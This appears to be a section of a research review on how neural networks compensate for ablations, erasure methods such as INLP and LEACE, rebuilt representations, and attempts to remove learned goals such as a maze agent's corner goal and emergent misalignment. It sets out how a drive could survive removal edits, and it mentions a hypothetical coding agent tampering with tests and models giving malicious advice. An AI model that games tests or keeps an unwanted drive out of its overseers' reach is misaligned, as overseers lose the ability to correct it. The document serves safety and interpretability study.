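These results come from one task, name retrieval in template sentences, in models of up to 12 billion parameters. They cover only one trained model of each size, so some of the irregularities could be accidents of particular training runs. Models of similar size can also compensate by very different amounts. The 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues studied made up for about 70% of the loss when they ablated middle layers during factual recall, while Pythia-6.9B made up for about a third of the loss from ablating its retrieval heads. Those experiments differ in the task, the model and the parts ablated, any of which could matter more than size.

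Even if repair continues to weaken as models grow, a behaviour would not necessarily be easier to remove from a larger model. Weaker repair makes ablation scores more accurate, and less of the behaviour returns after an edit. But Gupta and colleagues identified 389 retrieval heads in the 12B model, compared with 98 in the 410M model. Ablations that removed about 0.85 logits from the 12B model left most of its 4.3-logit margin in place, mainly because so much of the original support came from other parts of the model.

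### What a researcher could find before an edit

Standing couplings leave evidence in the intact network. A researcher who already knew some of the components that carry a drive could weaken the signal in them slightly and measure how the contributions of later components change. Extrapolating each trend to zero signal would predict what every component would do after the edit. The edit should include the components that would still support the behaviour, but not those that would only oppose it less.

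Mistral's neuron 4907 shows how this could work. It contributes 0.002 logits in the intact model, and its fitted line gives about 0.049 at a dose of ½. The researcher could use those two values to predict its contribution of 0.095 after the core's signal is gone. Its weights would also have made it a good candidate, because they match the core's output more closely than those of most other units tested in that model.

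For a drive, this approach would need pairs of situations that differ mainly in whether the drive is active, and a line that holds for more than a single-token answer, but neither is certain to be available.

Gong and colleagues proved that no test that examines the parts of the intact model one at a time can detect a fully dormant backup. Slightly weakening the known components would reveal the backup only if its contribution grew gradually. If it became active only after most of the signal had gone, the researcher would have to ablate the known components and then test the remaining ones again.

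## Several copies of the same information in one layer

Directions within a single activation vector can substitute for one another, as heads and neurons can. A vector with hundreds of dimensions can hold several versions of the same information.

### A variable stored twice

In Jiang's example of h = (y, y), ablating the direction of a probe that reads the first coordinate leaves (0, y). The effect on behaviour depends on which coordinate the later layers use:

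| Later layers use | Old probe | New probe | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | Fails | Succeeds | Stops |
| Second coordinate | Fails | Succeeds | Continues |

If the behaviour continues, a researcher could wrongly conclude that it doesn't depend on y. If it stops, the network still holds a copy of y that later layers could start using after further training.

In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) had made the same argument about grammar. They also found such redundancy in BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words and whose activations are 768-dimensional vectors. They estimated how much information each half of the vector contained about a word's place in the grammatical structure of its sentence. The first half contained 2.2 nats (a unit of information) and the second 2.6, but the whole vector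 contained only 2.7, so most of the information was in both halves.

To make a probe use every copy, researchers hid a random part of the vector from it at each training step. Edits based on these probes changed the predictions of some fine-tuned models that edits based on ordinary probes had not affected.

### What a new probe recovers

Jiang trained small networks on three tasks that require keeping track of something along a sequence:

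- **Parity:** whether the number of 1s so far in a binary string is odd or even.
- **Permutations:** which of six possible orders three objects are in after a series of rearrangements.
- **Brackets:** how many brackets are currently open, from 0 to 10.

The networks had four layers and 128-dimensional activations. The five architectures were a transformer, two versions of Mamba (which updates a running state instead of using attention) and two older recurrent networks. Four training runs for each combination gave 60 networks.

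In each of 60 networks, Jiang ablated the direction that a linear probe used and then trained a new probe on the ablated activations. In 58 of them, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a similar result for a signal about truth in a language model with 3,584-dimensional activations.

The networks' behaviour matched both rows of the table. On the bracket task, ablating one direction removed close to a third of task accuracy, although the new probe recovered the depth as well as before. On parity and permutations, the loss was at most 4.9%. An appendix to the same paper gives larger losses on parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, so the behavioural figures are less certain than the probe results.

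This refit check requires training only one more probe, but it needs data that wasn't used to choose the directions. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), removing three of 4,096 directions seemed to cut a classifier's accuracy from 51.4% to 25.8%. When the researchers chose the directions on one half of the data and tested on the other, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

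### Iterative nullspace projection

If a new probe still works, a researcher can delete its direction too. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, turned this into an algorithm called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project the probe's direction out of every activation.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.
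4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common answer.

Each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones, so each round deletes one more dimension for a property with two values, and several for a property with more values. In the example h = (y, y), a second round would delete the second coordinate.

Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove gender from word vectors. A linear classifier separated male-associated from female-associated words perfectly before the removal, and its accuracy was 49.3% after 35 rounds. They also compared ten directions found by INLP with ten chosen by hand, such as the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". Removing the INLP directions reduced the classifier's accuracy to 54.4%, but removing the hand-picked ones reduced it only to 80.7%. Removing directions based on obvious examples of a property can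 therefore leave behind much of what a network stores about it.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to erase a property from BERT's activations, then measured how well the model still predicted words from the edited vectors. If accuracy falls, the model may have been using the property.

A probe could read some properties that the model apparently did not use at that point. For example, a probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, but word prediction accuracy was 94.0% before the 36 directions carrying this information were deleted and 94.2% after. This is better evidence against a role for the property than finding no effect from ablating one direction, because INLP also deleted the other directions from which a linear probe could read it.

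Jiang applied the same test to the small networks and reported the relative loss:

relative loss = (intact accuracy − accuracy after deletion) / (intact accuracy − chance)

A loss of 1 means the network can only guess. For example, a fall in accuracy from 98% to 64% on a task with two answers is a loss of 34/48 = 0.71. On parity and permutations, where single directions had mattered little, INLP caused a loss of 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture. Deleting the same number of random directions caused a loss of at most 0.039.

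Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained language models with 768-dimensional activations on parity and deleted up to 256 directions from one layer:

| Model | Loss, one direction | Loss, INLP | Loss, random directions | Probe accuracy before INLP | Probe accuracy after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.036 | 0.71 | 0.024 | 98% | 54% |
| Mamba-130M | 0.0002 | 0.89 | 0.013 | 98% | 64% |

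A researcher who ablated only one direction would have concluded that neither model needed this information. The larger losses varied a lot between training runs, with standard deviations of 0.35 for Pythia and 0.19 for Mamba. The erasure was incomplete. Across parity and brackets, INLP brought the probe to chance in only 4 of 16 fine-tuned models before reaching the limit of 256 directions. Jiang therefore treats the losses as lower bounds on the effect of complete erasure.

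### Why the controls matter

Deleting many dimensions harms a network regardless of what they contain. On the bracket task, removing 100 of the small transformer's 128 dimensions with INLP caused a loss of 0.93, but removing 100 random directions also caused a loss of 0.59. With only 32 directions, the losses were 0.83 for INLP and 0.04 for random directions, which is much clearer evidence that the network used the bracket depth. A loss from subspace deletion therefore means little without the loss from deleting a random subspace of the same size.

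Even with this control, deleting these directions may have done more damage than deleting random ones simply because it removed more of the activation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that k random directions out of d carry only about k/d of an activation's squared length, whereas a subspace the model relies on may carry much more. For single directions, Jiang controlled for this by comparing each probe's direction with random ones along which the activations varied about as much. The subspace comparisons matched only the number of dimensions, so some of the 0.71 and 0.89 could come from losing other information.

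The deleted directions may also carry features that tend to occur with the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, found that a probe gives weight to such features even in a setting designed to favour learning the property alone. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the labels for the deleted property and retrained its output stage. Deleting broad word classes, such as noun and verb, had reduced word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, and the labels raised it to 97.3%. After they deleted grammatical roles, such as subject and object, the labels restored accuracy only to 73.8%, so this deletion had also removed other information.

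### Erasure in one step

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a way to erase a property without repeated probing. They proved that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the property. A linear probe's average output for a group is its output at the group's average activation. If all the groups have the same average, the probe's output doesn't differ between them on average, and any variation around that average cannot improve its expected loss. (The proof covers convex loss functions, which include the usual ones for training probes.)

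Their method, least-squares concept erasure or LEACE, makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For a property with two values, the formula reduces to

h′ = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Here μ is the average of all activations, δ is the difference between the two groups' averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the dimensions vary together. If Σ has no inverse, the formula uses a pseudoinverse instead. The fraction measures how far h lies towards one group, and the formula subtracts that much of δ. LEACE can measure along one direction and subtract along another, whereas directional ablation uses the same direction for both.

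In the example h = (y, y), where y is 1 or −1, the group averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Their difference lies along (1, 1), so LEACE subtracts both coordinates at once and leaves (0, 0). INLP needed two rounds only because its first probe used only one coordinate.

The number of directions INLP removes doesn't measure how many copies there are. A probe gives more weight to dimensions with little noise, so its direction need not match the difference between the class averages, and projecting it out can leave part of that difference behind. When Belrose and colleagues erased word classes from BERT, INLP deleted 360 dimensions and LEACE deleted 17. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) also found that a single projection based on group averages hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. Jiang attributes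 the incomplete erasure in the pretrained models to greater redundancy in wider activations, but INLP itself may be part of the reason. Parity has only two values, so LEACE would need one direction to equalise the averages.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated part of the BERT study with both methods. The intact model predicted 94.1% of words correctly.

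| Property erased | Method | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Grammatical role | LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Detailed word class | INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Detailed word class | LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Broad word class | INLP | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Broad word class | LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |

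For the first two properties, INLP used about as many projections as BERT has dimensions, and random deletion did more damage than INLP did. Those two INLP results are therefore no evidence that BERT uses either property. With LEACE, erasing the property always did more damage than random deletion. But the damage was fairly small, either because BERT depends only modestly on these properties or because it can use information that LEACE doesn't remove.

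### What linear erasure leaves behind

INLP and LEACE remove only information that a linear probe can recover. Suppose a network stores y, which is 1 or −1, as h = (a, ay), where a is 1 or −1 at random. The two coordinates are equal when y = 1 and opposite when y = −1. The average of h is (0, 0) for both values of y, so LEACE changes nothing, but a layer of neurons can recover y by comparing the coordinates. Similarly, Ravfogel and colleagues found that after INLP had reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 49.3%, a small nonlinear network could still recover gender from the word vectors with 85.0% accuracy.

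Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) show in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that when a layer still encodes information nonlinearly after linear erasure, later layers can make it linearly decodable again. They applied LEACE at layer 9 of a vision model to erase information about whether a bird's background was land or water. A refitted linear probe at that layer had a ROC-AUC of 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Linear probes worked again within two layers. The model was still being trained with the erasure in place, which may have strengthened the nonlinear encoding.

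One of Jiang's Mamba networks may be another case. After INLP removed 23 directions from its last layer, a new probe scored only 51.4% on parity, where guessing gives 50%, but the network still solved the task as well as before. Only the final normalisation and the output layer came after the edit, so they may have recovered the answer from a nonlinear encoding, though Jiang does not identify one.

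Some newer methods target nonlinear information. *MANCE* (2026) describes one that repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves the activations towards the probe's decision boundary. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), a property became steadily harder to recover as the method preserved fewer dimensions, so more thorough erasure left fewer dimensions for other information. Belrose and colleagues note that erasers designed against one type of nonlinear probe have often failed against others. They suspect that no practical method can block every nonlinear probe without damaging the activations, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data were generated.

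Linearly readable information can also remain within part of the data. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender may be unreadable across a whole set of biographies but still readable among the nurses, because the average representations of men's and women's biographies match overall but differ within that subgroup. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore distinguishes erasure across a whole dataset from erasure within each group. Similarly, an eraser fitted on a mixture of tasks could leave a drive's signal readable within one kind of task.

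Other layers can hold the property too. After Elazar and colleagues removed information about broad word classes from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual. Belrose and colleagues address this with concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. They fit an eraser at the first layer, pass the edited activations to the next layer, fit an eraser there, and repeat. Erasers fitted separately on the intact model could miss some of the property, because each edit changes the activations that later layers produce.

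Scrubbing word classes from Llama-7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random deletions left it at 0.69. In Pythia-12B, scrubbing raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than predicting each token from its overall frequency (2.66). This suggests scrubbing disrupted more than the model's knowledge of word classes.

An edit at one token's position can also miss copies at other positions. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, studied how BERT makes a verb agree with its subject. BERT encoded number in different subspaces for nouns and verbs, so a direction found on nouns would not erase the information from verbs. The information moved from the noun to the verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly through other words in the sentence. Erasing it only at the noun could be too late by the middle layers,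 because other positions would already hold it.

Redundant components can write to the same directions. In the small transformer that counted brackets, all four heads in the first layer attended to the text in nearly the same way. Jiang concludes that they wrote the same depth signal and that no single head was necessary. Yet deleting 32 directions after that layer removed most of the network's ability to do the task. If several components write a drive's signal into one subspace, editing that subspace could remove the signal from all of them, and the researcher wouldn't have to find each one.

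## Representations that are rebuilt after they are removed

Even after an edit completely deletes a signal at one layer, the network can compute it again a few layers later from the evidence that remains. This differs from redundancy, in which a second copy of the signal survives the edit.

### Where a deleted signal can come back from

Suppose a network's output depends on whether two switches are in the same position. The network stores the positions as a and b, each 1 or −1 at random, and an early layer writes their product into a third coordinate, so the residual stream holds (a, b, ab). Deleting the third coordinate leaves (a, b, 0). LEACE would do the same, because a and b give a linear probe no information about their product. If a later layer also multiplies a by b, the stream becomes (a, b, ab) again, and every layer after that works as it did before the edit.

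Within a single forward pass, the later layers of an ordinary transformer receive information about the text only through the residual stream. They can recover a deleted fact about the text only from evidence that the edit left there, either in another form or at another token's position. Removing all such evidence from every position would prevent recovery, but it would usually also delete much of the text's content.

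A signal can also return from outside the edited vectors. The model runs its early layers again for every token it writes, and they can recompute the signal from the text. Weights in later layers may also add the signal regardless of the text. A drive that is active in nearly every situation could work this way, and in that case deleting its signal at an early layer would not change what the later layers add.

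### Rebuilding within one pass of an ordinary model

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE after the model's first block to erase the direction that encodes how spatially extended an object appears. Immediately after the next attention layer, a linear probe could again explain 90.9% of the variance in this property, compared with 91.2% without the erasure. The edit also made the object's redshift harder to read, and that damage lasted longer. At the end of the encoder, the probe's score was still 0.054 lower for redshift but only 0.023 lower for spatial extent, the intended target.

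Rebuilding could also explain why the same edit matters more in some layers than in others. Elazar and colleagues found that later layers of BERT largely recovered word classes after an early erasure. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues erased word classes from one layer of BERT at a time. Edits up to layer 8 changed the model's word predictions only mildly, and the edit at layer 11 changed them most. They conclude that BERT mainly uses word classes at layer 11. But an early edit also leaves more layers after it that could restore the information, and this experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

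Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, found a similar pattern in merged language models. Merging adds the weight changes from two separately fine-tuned copies of a model to the original. Zhu isolated the part of the merged model's activations that goes beyond the sum of the two separate effects:

I = h(both) − h(first only) − h(second only) + h(neither)

Each h is the activation with those weight changes in place. When Zhu deleted this term at an early layer, it returned to about 99% of its normal size and pointed in almost the same direction. The later layers still contained both weight changes, so they produced the combined effect again. Deleting the term had a lasting effect mainly near the output.

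The term returned after it was deleted, but deleting it persistently at every position repaired none of the damage in the merged models that performed very badly. A researcher who sees a deleted signal return therefore still has to test whether the behaviour depends on it.

Later layers can correct a wrong value as well as fill in a missing one. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which write a text by refining it over many steps and track their progress internally. When the researchers changed this signal at layer 6, probes read almost the same value by the final blocks as in an undisturbed run, although extreme changes persisted.

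A network can also use the same information from its input at several layers. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) examined a model that often used a name in its input as a shortcut to the answer. Blocking attention to the name in one layer reduced use of the shortcut by up to 41.2 percentage points, but blocking it in four neighbouring layers together had a larger effect.

Some deleted signals do not return in time to be useful. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) describes a task about months in which Llama-3.1-8B first combines two inputs and then adds a third. Deleting the two-input combination at layer 15 prevented the sharp rise in the three-input combination that normally occurs around layer 18. One measure of the three-input combination recovered slightly in later layers, while the other stayed far below normal. The later step needed the earlier result, and the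 remaining layers did not make up for its loss.

### Looped transformers

Rebuilding should be easier in a looped transformer, which applies the same layers several times before it outputs a token. The layers that first computed a signal run again after the edit. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, compared two looped models with an ordinary one:

- Ouro-2.6B applies its 48 layers four times. Its developers trained the state at the end of every loop to predict the next token.
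- Huginn-0125 repeats a core of four layers, 16 times in these experiments, and feeds the encoded input into the core again each time.
- Qwen3.6-27B applies each of its 64 layers once.

Wang and Reid found a direction for each word by estimating which change at a given layer would, on average, most raise that word's score later. They then took questions that each model answered correctly and deleted the direction for the concept in the question, such as "France" in a question about its capital. They did this at every token position and counted the answers that stayed correct.

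A second test deleted ten directions at each layer and position. The early edit in the table covers only loop 2 in Ouro, or the middle of three windows of repetitions in Huginn. The late edit covers only the last loop in Ouro or the last window in Huginn.

| Deletion | Ouro (of 42) | Huginn (of 28) | Qwen (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, all edited layers | 30 | 17 | 26 |
| One direction, early edit | 42 | 28 | – |
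| One direction, late edit | 32 | 17 | – |
| Ten directions, all edited layers | 0 | 1 | 23 |
| Ten directions, early edit | 6 | 27 | – |
| Ten directions, late edit | 0 | 0 | – |
| Ten random words' directions, all edited layers | 37 | 26 | 35 |

Deleting one concept at loop 2 of Ouro changed none of the 42 answers, whereas deleting it in loops 2 to 4 changed 12. The first result alone does not show that later loops restored the concept, since the model may not have needed it at loop 2. Wang and Reid also swapped one concept for another and tracked the answers across loops. Swaps at loop 2 that failed had worked at first, but later loops undid them. The new answer typically ranked 7th among all tokens at the end of loop 2 and fell to 44th by loop 4, while the original answer returned to first place.

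Swapping the concept only at loop 2 changed the answer as intended in 21% of trials, compared with 38% when it was swapped at loops 2 to 4. Later loops can undo an edit made that early. Swapping it only at loop 4 succeeded in 25% of trials. No later loop could undo that edit, but the original answer was already in first place, and one edit was often too weak to displace it.

Deleting the ten directions reduced correct answers from 42 to 6. These were the word directions that best reconstructed each activation in an unedited run, so they covered whatever concepts were most active there, possibly including the answer, rather than ten copies of the deleted concept. The drop shows that later loops could not recover from losing this wider set of information. Deleting the directions of ten random words did little damage, but random directions probably also carry less of the activation.

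The early edit in Huginn is weaker evidence of rebuilding. A direction found for one repetition stays valid for only about two more, so an early deletion might fail because later repetitions represent the concept differently. Changing the input gave a clearer result. When Wang and Reid replaced the core's input with another prompt's, the model switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when the replacement began at repetition 12. When they cut off the input after seven repetitions, the correct answer's typical rank fell from 11th to 2,749th within one repetition and then to chance. Huginn seems to keep recomputing the answer from the input instead of storing it.

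*Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) explains that feeding in the input repeatedly encourages such a model to settle into a state determined by the input. A simple example is the rule

next s = 0.5s + e

With e = 3, s settles at 6. If someone sets s to 0, it goes to 3, 4.5 and 5.25, moving back towards 6. To change the result permanently, they would have to change e or the rule, or reset s at every step. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that looped language models often settle too, although different layers in the loop can settle into different states.

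In the Qwen experiments, Wang and Reid edited layers 24 to 48 together, so they did not test whether an ordinary model rebuilds a concept after an edit at one layer. An ordinary model runs each layer only once per pass, so it can rebuild a signal only if a later layer can also compute it.

### Recovery while the model is writing

Ordinary language models repeat their computation for each new token, and the result can depend on what the model has already written. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, tested whether a model could return to its task while they kept disturbing it. They gave 38 practical questions to Llama-3.3-70B and added a direction for an unrelated topic to its activations at one layer, for every token it wrote. When asked to explain probability, the model once began writing about standing, sitting and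 lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again, this time mostly on the right subject.

The model visibly restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses. In 3.8%, the last attempt was also better than the first, as scored by another language model. The rate was below 1% in four smaller models. These figures exclude any recovery without an explicit restart.

Several controls help explain the recoveries:

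- **No disturbance.** None of 7,892 responses contained a restart.
- **Off-topic text alone.** The researchers gave the undisturbed model the beginning of an off-topic response and let it continue. It restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. In matched runs with the disturbance on, it restarted in 2–3% of cases and about half of the restarts helped.
- **On-topic text of the same length.** With the disturbance on, continuations scored 8.7 out of 100 on average with no text to continue from and 30.4 after ordinary on-topic text. The text that the model wrote after its own restarts scored 54.5.
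- **Ablation.** The researchers found 26 internal features associated with self-correction. Ablating them reduced successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, while ablating random features did not reduce them.

The second control shows that the model can detect the problem from its own text, so a restart is not evidence that it detects the disturbance in its activations. The third control suggests that recent on-topic text explains about half of the later improvement. Selection may explain some of the rest, because the researchers took the restarted texts from responses that had already recovered.

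Prompting had a much larger effect than ablating the 26 features. A prompt telling the model to stop and return to the subject if it noticed itself drifting raised restarts from 7.4% to 31.7% and successful restarts from 3.8% to 14.8%. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same.

This experiment added a distracting signal rather than deleting a drive, and the question stayed in the prompt, where the model could always read it. However, the study shows that text can bring a behaviour back while an internal edit is still active. An agent that had written down a plan before an edit, or that could read its goal in its instructions, might recover in the same way. The study gives no evidence that a drive would return without such text, and most responses showed no visible recovery.

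*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) examined the reverse problem of turning a false answer into a correct one. The researchers replaced activations at layer 20 with those from a correct run. This corrected 12.5% of the answers when done for one token and 33.3% when done for four. The paper concludes that a correction has to persist. But replacing activations at a single well-chosen early step corrected 29.2%, so timing may matter nearly as much as duration.

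### Recovery from damaged inputs

In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers without MLPs to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. They trained the models only on intact sequences, then replaced some of the numbers in the input with zeros. The larger, ten-layer model still predicted the next number correctly in 94.9% of tests when 10% of the numbers were replaced, 67.0% when 30% were replaced and 22.6% when half were replaced. The remaining numbers often contain enough information to infer the rule.

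To trace the recovery, the researchers restored activations from an intact run at selected positions. In the first layer, restoring a damaged position had about 20 times as much effect as restoring an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring undamaged positions had the larger effect, and in the last layers nearly all the effect came from restoring the position where the model makes its prediction. The same shift occurred in pretrained language models with up to 32 billion parameters. As with grammatical number in BERT, an edit at the position where the evidence first appears could come too late.

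Garg and Beck also ablated four, six or all eight attention heads in one layer at a time of the ten-layer model. Ablating all eight changed accuracy from 94.9% to 95.3% with 10% of the numbers replaced, and from 67.0% to 65.0% with 30% replaced. No single layer's heads seem essential for the recovery, but the ablated heads still passed on an equal mixture of everything before them. The figures are also averages over ten layers, which could hide moderate damage in one of them. Garg and Beck did not repeat the ablation in the pretrained models or ablate several layers together.

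Training can strengthen this kind of recovery. After fine-tuning on sequences with half of the numbers replaced, the ten-layer model could lose 90% of the numbers before its accuracy fell to 50%, compared with 40% before fine-tuning.

### Edits at one layer or one moment

A probe that finds nothing at the edited layer cannot show that a signal is permanently gone. Researchers also need to look for it in later layers and after the model has written more text. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a direction at all 80 layers of a model to prevent later layers from writing it back.

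The best evidence that ordinary models rebuild a removed representation within one pass comes from the astronomy model, BERT and the merged language models. These models rebuilt properties of the input or a by-product of merging, and no one has shown the same for a drive. The evidence from Ouro and Huginn is more direct, but their architecture gives them opportunities to rebuild that an ordinary model lacks. The steering experiment is the most relevant to ordinary agents, because they also read their own output.

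Further training can rebuild a removed signal even if the network does not restore it within a single forward pass. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* analyses this in a simplified network. Before an ablation, a well-trained network's errors are unrelated to the feature, so training does not change its weights. An exact ablation removes the feature's contribution to the prediction, so the errors then depend on the feature and training immediately starts to restore it. If the ablation stays in place, the feature returns along a direction that the network already uses for something else, and a researcher who checked only the original direction would miss it. A drive could return in the same way if developers kept training an edited agent on tasks that reward the drive.

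## Attempts to remove goals and dispositions from trained networks

Most of the experiments so far measured how a network chooses a single word or answers a narrow question. Researchers have also edited behaviours closer to a learned drive, including an agent's pursuit of a target in a maze, a language model's tendency to give harmful answers, and habits such as flattery. The edits often weaken the behaviour greatly, but some of it usually remains.

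It can remain for different reasons, and each calls for a different next step:

- **A parallel pathway.** Other components or directions also carry the signal, or begin to carry it after the edit. The researcher has to find them and include them.
- **An imprecise edit.** The edit has the right target but misses part of it, for example because the researcher estimated a direction from too few examples. A better estimate may be enough.
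- **A different behaviour under the same name.** The remaining cases come from another mechanism, which people happen to describe with the same word. It needs an edit of its own, or none.

Suppose an ablation reduces a coding agent's test tampering from 40% of tasks to 15%. The remaining cases could come from a second pathway or from a slight error in the ablated direction. The agent may also have changed the tests in those cases because they contained mistakes, not because of a drive to make tests pass. The 15% rate doesn't show which explanation is right.

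### A maze agent with two goals

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for goals inside an agent that another team had trained by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. The agent is a network of 15 convolutional layers that receives a picture of the maze and chooses one of five actions. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area of squares in the top-right corner. When the cheese can be anywhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner instead, so training had produced a second, unintended goal.

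Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model based on three distances predicted the agent's choice 82.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for path length, although only path length affects how quickly the agent can reach the reward. They concluded that the agent has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

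About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. By inspecting them, the researchers found 11 channels that track the location of the cheese. They then edited the activations in several ways:

- **Swapping in another maze.** They replaced the 11 channels' activations with those from a different maze. If the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, the agent's most likely action at the point where the paths separate changed in 40% of cases. If the cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11%. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the location of the cheese, but not only through it.
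- **Setting one number.** Raising a single activation, out of 32,768, often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, even past the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner.
- **Subtracting a vector.** They subtracted the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze. The agent became much less likely to move towards the cheese. Adding the same vector did not make it more likely to do so.

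The researchers call the goal representation redundant because 11 channels track the same location, and distributed because those channels do not make up the whole representation. To measure this, they removed the cheese from the maze and tried to send the agent to each square by editing channels. They scored each attempt by the average probability, per step, that the agent would follow the direct path. In 13-by-13 mazes, editing one channel gave 0.647 and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Placing real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese.

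Eleven channels can carry the same information without being redundant in the strict sense that any one of them could support the behaviour alone. Editing one channel was often enough to redirect the agent, but editing several worked better, even when the researchers made the single edit stronger. This suggests that later layers partly add the channels together.

The study did not test whether deleting the 11 channels would stop the agent from seeking cheese. The subtraction came closest to a removal, and it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the agent. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. The edit therefore seems to have removed information about the cheese's location but left the attraction to cheese intact. If someone had moved the cheese across the maze, the agent would presumably have gone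 after it again.

The unintended goal was harder to weaken. The researchers built a vector for the corner by comparing each maze with a version in which the agent could get further into the corner. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but to their surprise, subtracting it did not have the opposite effect. Other parts of the network may carry the corner goal. The vector may also match the goal poorly, because it captures the effect of making the corner more accessible, and an ordinary maze may contain little of that signal to subtract. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

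### Broad misalignment after narrow training

Language models can acquire a broad tendency from narrow training. Jan Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. One model trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

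Emergent misalignment is useful for studying removal because it appears in many situations and researchers can compare the misaligned model with the original. It resembles a drive more than choosing a name does, but harmful answers alone do not show that a model is pursuing an outcome.

In 2025, Soligo and colleagues reported that much of this behaviour might depend on one shared direction, which they calculated by subtracting a model's average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on different harmful datasets gave directions with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Edits based on one model's direction could also suppress misalignment in another. If this held generally, a researcher could find the direction once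 and delete it from any such model.

Li and colleagues found that it does not hold generally. The original comparisons used bad medical, financial and sports advice, which all have the form of a person asking for advice. When the researchers compared training data with different forms, much of the similarity disappeared:

| Original model | Training data compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
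| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and odd aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and odd tastes written as code | −0.12 |

They then deleted directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Unedited, this model gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Deleting its own direction reduced the rate to 1.30%. Deleting the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model instead raised the rate to 15.28%. That direction may help restrain the medical model, but the researchers did not test why the rate rose.

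This evidence suggests that misalignment from insecure code and misalignment from medical advice are at least partly different behaviours. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a related setting, where misalignment directions differed between subjects. Li and colleagues also found that a model's answers were less misaligned the further a question was from the training data, as measured in the original model's activations, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Models that were simply told to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

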